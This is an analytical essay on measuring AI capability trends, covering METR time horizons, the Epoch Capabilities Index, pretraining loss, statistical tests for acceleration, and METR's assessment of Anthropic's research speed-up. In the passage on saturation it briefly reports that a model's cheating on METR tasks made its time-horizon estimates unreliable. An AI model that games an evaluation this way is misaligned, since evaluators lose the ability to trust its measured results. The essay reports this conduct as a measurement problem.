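Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. No task in the January set is longer than 30 hours. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, even the longest tasks are less than twice the horizon, and beyond them the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the curve. The upper limit of 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is far longer than any task it attempted.

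METR's March research note shows that results near this limit can be odd. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because the curve could now be steeper, so it crossed the 50% line sooner. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

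A few tasks can also make a large difference. Without the tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did so well on the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the result is just noise from using a small set of tasks.

METR needed longer tasks, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for ones lasting from 16 hours to five days. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than the earlier ones. The update also covered a separate index, MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues model alongside the time horizon. A change of tasks in January altered the recent doubling time by a fifth, so results from the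 new tasks should be joined to the old trend line only if METR has tested some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

Some of the new tasks require judgment, which the earlier tasks mostly did not. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon for software tasks does not directly apply to other work. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are also far shorter for everyday work inside AI companies.

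### Whether the method creates the straight line

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, raises the more basic objection that the exponential trend may come from METR's method. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the straight line on the logarithmic chart. As evidence, it reproduces the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, ignoring which tasks the model solved.

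The exponential trend does not come from the logistic curve. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight-line fit and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter assumed nothing about the curve's overall shape and tested, for each task length separately, whether the success rate could be 50%. This gave wider intervals but a similar trend. The essayist then leaned towards thinking that the logistic assumption did not matter.

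*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports much the same for a set of mathematical programming problems. A curve in which success decays exponentially with human time ranked models similarly to METR's curve and gave horizons of about the same size.

The spacing of the tasks matters more. Suppose a test has 228 tasks that take from one second to 30 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range covers almost 17 doublings, so each doubling contains about 14 tasks, or 6% of the total. A model that solves another 6% of the tasks has roughly doubled its time horizon. If scores rise steadily by 12 percentage points a year, the horizon therefore grows exponentially, doubling every six months.

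The gains do not have to be steady, though. If scores rose by 12 points in the first year, six in the second and three in the third, the doubling time would go from six months to a year and then to two years, and the line would visibly bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons. The straight line is therefore a real finding about how fast scores on these tasks rose. The objection is right that the same finding could appear as linear growth in the score.

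The hours get their meaning from the link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting the relationship bend wherever the data required it, then checking the result on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their version predicted success better on all 12 of their measures.

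The relationship was close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

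Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's original chart, so METR's line seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the hours are doubtful. We don't know whether the relationship between ability and hours stays straight for tasks that take several weeks. If it flattens or steepens there, the pace of progress could appear to change suddenly.

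Hours are also a questionable unit of capability. The horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and few people who used both models would say it was. The logarithm of the horizon matches ordinary judgment better, but on that scale the growth is linear.

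### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale using the results of many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. The theory gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In ECI, models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

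score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the known scores at once gives the values of C, D and a. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. ECI can therefore keep tracking progress after any one benchmark saturates, by using harder ones.

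Suppose a benchmark has an a of 0.1, the best model scores 20% on it, and ECI rises by 14 points a year.

| Year | ECI, relative to the start | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.25 to 1 |
| 1 | +14 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | +28 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | +42 | 94% | 17 to 1 |

The same progress is linear in ECI, S-shaped in the score and exponential in the odds. None of these scales is the natural one. On a benchmark with an a of 0.05, the odds would double each year instead of quadrupling, so the change in the odds per ECI point varies between benchmarks.

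The zero has no meaning either, because adding 1,000 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would change none of the predicted scores. OpenAI's o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6 and its later model o3 has 147.1, but saying that o3 is 8% more capable would be meaningless.

METR's formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of human time in place of D. A straight line in ECI can therefore describe the same progress as an exponential curve in hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that ECI can include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, but its units are harder to interpret than hours.

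A change in the slope of ECI is more informative than its straightness, but interpreting it depends on two assumptions. The first is that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. The second is that the benchmarks keep measuring the same kind of ability. If newer tests contain more mathematics and programming, the ECI scores of models trained especially for those subjects will rise faster than they would have with the older mix of tests.

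Small differences in ECI mean little. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a width equal to nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss needs no test questions. A language model reads text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

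loss = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lowering the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 9.5%, so when loss falls steadily, perplexity falls exponentially.

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, but no model can reach it on ordinary text, because many sentences could continue in several reasonable ways. The lowest possible loss is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how large an improvement is. If the minimum were 1.5, going from 2.7 to 2.6 would remove a twelfth of the avoidable loss, while going from 1.7 to 1.6 would remove half.

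Loss is also an average over all tokens, though some matter far more than others. In a program of 1,000 tokens, ten might decide whether it works. If a model's probability for each of those ten rises from one in eight to one in two, the average loss falls by only 0.014, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand.

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. A loss of 2.0 on tokens of four characters is 0.5 per character, while a loss of 2.2 on tokens of five characters is 0.44, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor. The levels of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are therefore not directly comparable. Loss also does not measure any gains from reinforcement learning.

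### Which measure to use

For long-run trends, the time horizon and ECI are the most useful measures, provided the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic axis and ECI on a linear one. A bend that appears in both is more convincing than a bend in one, although the two measures share some weaknesses, especially a reliance on tasks a computer can score. Pretraining loss is a helpful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Percentage scores and preference ratings are better for comparing models released around the same time.

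| Measure | Unit | Range | Blind spots | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score | Share of tasks solved | 0 to 100%, or less if some tasks are broken | Improvement near the ceiling | Many older tests are saturated |
| Human preference rating | Points; 120 points double the odds of winning | No fixed limits | Size of an improvement; requests that voters rarely make | Useful while people can tell the outputs apart |
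| ECI | Points with an arbitrary zero | No fixed limits, but needs harder benchmarks as old ones saturate | Changes in the mix of benchmarks | Frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| Time horizon | Hours of human expert work | About a second to 16 hours with the January 2026 tasks | Work that is hard to score automatically; uncertain lengths of long tasks | METR added much longer tasks in November |
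| Pretraining loss | Average negative log-probability per token | Down to an unknown minimum above zero | Reinforcement learning; tool use; which tokens matter | Still falling, but hard to compare between companies |

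## Testing whether a trend is steady, speeding up or slowing

Even on a single measure, the apparent pace depends heavily on which models one compares. In METR's original estimates, the time horizon grew from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November. That is a doubling every 247 days, slower than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 137 days, faster than the long-run trend.

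A good test leaves little room for such choices. It has six steps:

1. Decide which models count and when the trend starts, before looking at the results.
2. Plot the measure on a logarithmic axis, or on a linear one if the measure is already logarithmic, like pretraining loss.
3. Fit several curves that would mean different things, such as a straight line, a line with a break, a curve that bends upward and one that levels off.
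4. Fit each curve to the earlier data only, and compare how well they predict the later data.
5. Remove each model in turn to see whether the answer changes.
6. Report the range of doubling times that fit the data, along with the dates they cover.

The fourth step is needed because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one. For example, a straight line is a special case of a quadratic curve, so the best quadratic can never fit worse than the best line. Some of the quadratic's advantage may come from fitting random errors in the data, which does not help it predict new results.

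### A worked example

METR's January 2026 table gives new estimates for seven models. If we count only those that set a record when they came out, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, six remain. We exclude Claude Opus 4 because o3 had already done better.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
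| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The simplest way to estimate the doubling time is to compare Opus 4.5 with one earlier model. The ranges below assume that the errors in the two models' horizons are independent.

| Starting model | Days before Opus 4.5 | Growth | Doubling time | Rough 95% range |
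|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 986 | 91-fold | 151 days | 123 to 196 days |
| o3 | 222 | 2.6-fold | 158 days | 83 days to nearly five years |
| GPT-5 | 109 | 1.5-fold | 188 days | 53 days to no growth at all |

The doubling times lengthen from 151 to 188 days as the starting point gets later, but their ranges are too wide to conclude that progress was slowing. The ranges are probably somewhat wider than they should be, because the models attempted the same tasks and some of their errors cancel out. Even with narrower ranges, the comparison with GPT-5 would prove very little.

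Comparing neighbouring models reveals little about the trend because the same error in a horizon changes the estimated growth rate nine times as much over 109 days as over 986. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were 240 minutes instead of 320, the doubling time measured from GPT-4, released 986 days earlier, would rise from 151 days to 162. Measured from GPT-5, released 109 days earlier, it would rise from 188 days to 659.

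Fitting a line to all six models uses more of the data. On a logarithmic axis, the best-fitting straight line gives a doubling time of 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with a fuller set of models. Removing any one of the four models from 2025 changes the doubling time by less than three days. But removing the first GPT-4 lowers it to 112 days, and removing the November 2023 version raises it to 151.

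That November version counts as a record only because its estimated horizon was six seconds longer than its predecessor's. Both estimates have intervals running from under two minutes to about seven, so nobody knows which version was better. Including the November version changes the doubling time by two weeks.

Later models can test the six-model line on data that wasn't used to fit it. They can also test an alternative line, fitted to only the four models from 2025, with a doubling time of 120 days. Metavert lists METR's estimates for two later models that set records.

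| Model | Predicted by the line from 2023 | Predicted by the line from 2025 | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7.4 hours | 9.1 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10.1 hours | 12.9 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

The steeper line did better both times, but all four predictions fall inside the intervals. An analyst who counted every main release would see no sign that the trend had steepened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released between these two models, had horizons of 6.4 and 5.7 hours, below both lines.

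The later estimates are also not quite comparable with the January ones, because in March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The mistake had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend look too steep. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. That range is reasonable for the period as a whole, but it does not show whether the doubling time changed within it.

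### Why several curves fit equally well

The shape of the curve remains unclear even if we use the results on every task instead of one horizon per model. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. On the logarithmic scale, one was a straight line, two could bend upward and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

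| Shape on a logarithmic axis | Horizon reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levels off | Almost never | – |

The gap widens further out. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032, and the quadratic curve reaches it at the end of 2029. A fifth curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date, was no help because the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

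In the comments, a METR employee objected that the more unusual shapes would probably fit badly if the analysis went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The analyst added the older models and found that the four shapes still fit nearly equally well, although the data now had a visible kink that no smooth curve matched well. The analyst did not test a line with a break, which is the obvious shape to try when the data has a kink.

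Its method of comparison also has a weakness, because it scored each curve on results left out of the fit, most of which fell between other results in time. Curves that agree about the past will usually predict those in-between results equally well. To find out which curve forecasts better, an analyst has to fit them only to results up to a certain date and score them on the later ones.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

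Epoch AI did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 study. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch built the two indices with the same kind of statistics as ECI, so that steady progress would appear as a straight line on all four measures.

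For each measure, it fitted eight curves. In the formulas, t is time and y is the score.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Each group has its own constant doubling time, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Doubling time may change once |
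| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shrinks, but ever more gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate keeps rising, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Growth rate eventually rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Doubling time falls to zero at date t₀ |

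The researchers repeated the analysis with four rules for selecting data. Under the first, they used only models that set a record, and under the second, they used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the other two, they turned the records into daily series, either by keeping the best score constant until the next record or by drawing a line from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same under all four rules.

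To compare the curves, they used expanding-window validation. For the time horizon, they first fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. Then they added the next data point and refitted the curves, repeating this until the data ran out. They measured errors over several periods, from the next data point to 12 months ahead, but had decided in advance to use six months as the main test.

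Finally, they checked whether the choice of best curve depended on a few results. They removed one model at a time or, in the daily series, a tenth of the days at a time. If another curve did better than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials, they counted it among the best too. They describe this as an approximate check on which curves are close, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study could not give a precise growth rate.

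On WeirdML, a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

The study also warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. The three positive results are also not independent confirmations, because they come from many of the same models and reflect much the same skills.

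The study is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. If the doubling time shortened once and then stayed constant, the reasoning split would fit well. If it were still shrinking, one of the upward-bending curves should eventually fit best, but so far none clearly does. The study also didn't test for a coming plateau, since none of its eight curves levels off.

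### A logistic curve for the same data

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was about as consistent with the data as continued exponential growth, and presented this as a competing hypothesis rather than a forecast.

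The logistic curve matched the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the logistic curve because that curve has an extra parameter, both curves are scored on the data used to fit them, and errors are measured in minutes. Missing the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting half the true horizon for the first GPT-4 adds less than 10. The logistic curve was fitted to keep errors in minutes small, so it mainly had to match the models from 2025. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

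METR's objection to logistic fits is that small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. The algebra supports this. If E is the value that the early exponential would have reached and L is the ceiling, the logistic curve is at

y = E / (1 + E/L)

When the exponential reaches five hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 hours is at four hours, and one with a ceiling of 2,000 hours is at 4.99. Raising the ceiling 100-fold therefore raises the value by about a quarter. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours and an interval that spans a factor of four. METR's original paper also fitted a logistic curve and found a midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues, using newer data and a different measure of error, found that the midpoint had already passed.

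If the data cannot show where the ceiling is, they also cannot rule out a nearby one. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and results from later models have provided a test of that claim.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the fitted midpoint of June 2025, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, was already above that ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview about 17.

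The change of tasks in January 2026 complicates the comparison because it raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about five and a half hours, which is still below the 8.5 hours at the low end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The single logistic curve has therefore failed as a forecast. The title of the paper's later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is stronger than this record supports.

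Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which is harder to test. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the two parts add up, so one can keep the total rising while the other levels off. They estimated that base models passed their midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then level off.

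As evidence, they report that this version fitted much better than one with two exponentials, with a squared error of 204 compared with 2,875. However, the two-exponential version becomes METR's ordinary exponential if its reasoning part is set to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 340. The two-exponential version could therefore have had an error of 340 or less, so its much higher error must come largely from how they fitted it.

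The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so the time horizons above can't show which is more accurate. Other evidence from later in the year suggests that progress has not plateaued. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which leaves out reasoning training, has also fallen faster since February 2026, although the two-part model implies that base models should have been levelling off by then. Neither finding tests the two-part model directly, because that model predicts time horizons.

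### Common errors in reading trends

Choosing the period after seeing the data makes it easy to find a change of pace. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, instead splits the data at the start of 2024 and finds about tenfold growth a year since then, compared with threefold before. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 110 and 230 days.

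Estimated doubling times would vary from year to year even if the pace never changed. Suppose the true doubling time is always 131 days, six models come out at even intervals over a year, and each measured horizon has a typical random error of half a doubling, which is about what METR's intervals imply. In 95% of such years, the estimated doubling time would fall between about 92 and 226 days. Estimates of 185 days in one year and 135 in the next are both well within that range. When testing for a change in pace, a start date based on an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, is safer than one picked from the chart. Showing the result for every plausible start date is safer still.

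More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. For example, developers' ability to build models might double steadily every 131 days while, over one year, they go from releasing a model annually to releasing one monthly. The average lag between what developers could build and the best available model would fall from about six months to about two weeks. This drop would add 1.3 doublings to the year's usual 2.8, so the frontier would appear to double every 90 days. Epoch AI drew lines between records in one of its daily series to avoid this effect.

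Frequent releases also create more chances for a lucky result. If four equally capable models had independent errors as large as METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies, the highest of the four estimates would typically be about 45% too high, and a chart of record results would show that error as progress.

Saturation, in contrast, can make steady progress look like a slowdown. By spring 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and cheating then made results even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Mythos Preview's estimate in April was 17 hours, so the lowest figure suggests that progress had stopped, and the middle one suggests two doublings in under three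 months. METR considers none of the three reliable. If scores level off only on tests that models have nearly mastered and keep rising on harder ones, the cause is more likely to be saturation than a real slowdown.

A high R² does not prove that growth is exponential, although it is often treated as proof. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and METR reported 0.98 for its original trend. When a quantity has doubled many times, almost any rising line accounts for most of the variation. The six-model line in the worked example has an R² of 0.96, even though the horizon barely changed between the two versions of GPT-4 and then grew 17-fold in under 16 months.

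A straight line can have a high R² even when the growth rate has changed sharply. If a quantity doubles every 196 days for five years and then every 89 days for two, a single line fitted on a log scale to perfect, evenly spaced measurements has an R² of 0.97. Its doubling time is 158 days, which is far too slow for the last two years. The change is visible in the errors, because the line is too low at both ends and too high around the break.

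## Whether the speed-ups since 2024 are real, and what caused them

Analysts have reported three trend breaks since 2024: one across the industry when reasoning models appeared, one at Anthropic in late 2025, and one in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026. Each could be a change in slope, a one-off jump, or both.

A one-time jump in scores can easily be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on an index, plus a one-time jump of seven points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year rises by 25.5 points, 1.7 times the underlying rate. The error becomes visible only when later models gain 15 points a year again.

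### The 2024 break and reasoning models

In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and also improved faster. The timing suggests that reasoning training caused the faster improvement. But Epoch AI notes that several related changes came within a few months of one another. Developers increased reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering and to use more computing power on each answer.

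Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 narrow down the cause. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on one capability index. The difference must come from later training and from the longer answers that this training made useful. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 equals roughly 13 months of progress at that rate. The two indices are not identical, but their scores for o3 differ by only about two points.

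This is good evidence about the jump, but the steeper slope needs a cause that kept growing after the first reasoning models came out, most likely the amount of reinforcement learning. Some forecasters consider the faster pace temporary because reinforcement learning can't keep growing this quickly. It began as a tiny share of training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total computing power. If it starts at 1% of the total and grows 100-fold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share grows 25-fold a year and reaches half of the total after about 15 months. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total, and the extra progress fades.

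Even a temporary speed-up would leave models permanently ahead of the older trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days. Two years of doubling every 89 days would raise the time horizon as much as 4.4 years at the older pace. If the older pace then resumed, models would still reach every later level about 2.4 years early.

People who held this view at the start of 2026 expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared by April, when the time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was above the extrapolated trend. That does not refute the view, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve faster at about the time when reinforcement learning might have been nearing its limits, so gains from pretraining may have replaced gains from reinforcement learning.

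### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

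AECI is the main evidence that METR could publish. The team compared how Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025 with how they grew between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
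| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The choice of method evidently matters as much as random error. Some reasonable analyses find almost no speed-up, and the main analysis's 95% interval does not reflect this. METR's overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, and it was not unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

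Part of the speed-up may be a one-time jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, its previous largest. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

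In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, combined with a subsequent slope 1.63 times the earlier one, still fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, their scores add little information beyond the public models' scores.

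### Whether each company sped up once

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is much lower than its 1.9 for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the wider comparison understate Anthropic's progress.

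Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offered another explanation after METR published its assessment. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI trend by company. The slope of the industry's frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, overtook the others and then set the industry's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic has since taken the lead.

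On this account, two companies have each doubled their pace once, which does not mean that the industry as a whole is moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not be the same change that OpenAI went through about a year earlier, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. The AI agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much with research, so nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to them.

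The account fits METR's two figures. If Anthropic now leads, and its current pace is 1.9 times its own earlier pace but 1.4 times the industry's, then the industry used to move about 1.36 times as fast as Anthropic. We would expect this if OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic had not.

A change of leader can make a trend steeper even when no company speeds up. Suppose one company leads by ten points and gains ten a year, while another gains 20. After a year the second company takes the lead, and the frontier rises twice as fast although neither company has changed its pace. Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.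 Total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic came to account for more of the revenue.

Anthropic's scores complicate the delayed-arrival theory. According to oaoage, three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had almost the same pretraining loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Training after pretraining was therefore already adding about 15 points a year. The last of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a reasoning model released eight months before the break. The theory fits these scores only if Anthropic adopted the method early but expanded it greatly in late 2025.

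Mowshowitz reports that the material Anthropic showed METR staff included metrics on reinforcement learning and the compute used in each kind of training. The staff still judged that AI was the main cause of the current pace. Their judgment counts against nostalgebraist's theory, though outsiders cannot examine the reasons for it.

The possible causes lead to different expectations for the next year or two.

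| Cause of Anthropic's speed-up | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | The pace keeps rising as models improve, and other companies with equally good agents speed up too |
| Reinforcement learning expanded later than at OpenAI | Anthropic's faster pace holds for a while and then eases; OpenAI has no matching second break |
| A larger family of models | The old pace returns until the next increase in size |
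| Training closer to what benchmarks test | AECI rises faster than results on unfamiliar tests and in real work |

If Anthropic keeps its lead and its pace, the industry's ECI trend will steepen even if every other company continues as before. A steeper industry trend in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI is speeding up research in general. A second break at OpenAI, also measured by ECI, would be much stronger evidence.

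### How much of the speed-up AI caused

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but describes the guess as substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the contributions add, a pace of 1.9 would consist of the original 1, about 0.7 from AI and about 0.2 from everything else, so without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its original pace.

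Most of the reasons for this guess are secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 figure against public models, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

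One way to test the guess is to work out how much AI would have to help researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, did this in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, and AI research assistance speeds up only the software. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That corresponds to software having supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.
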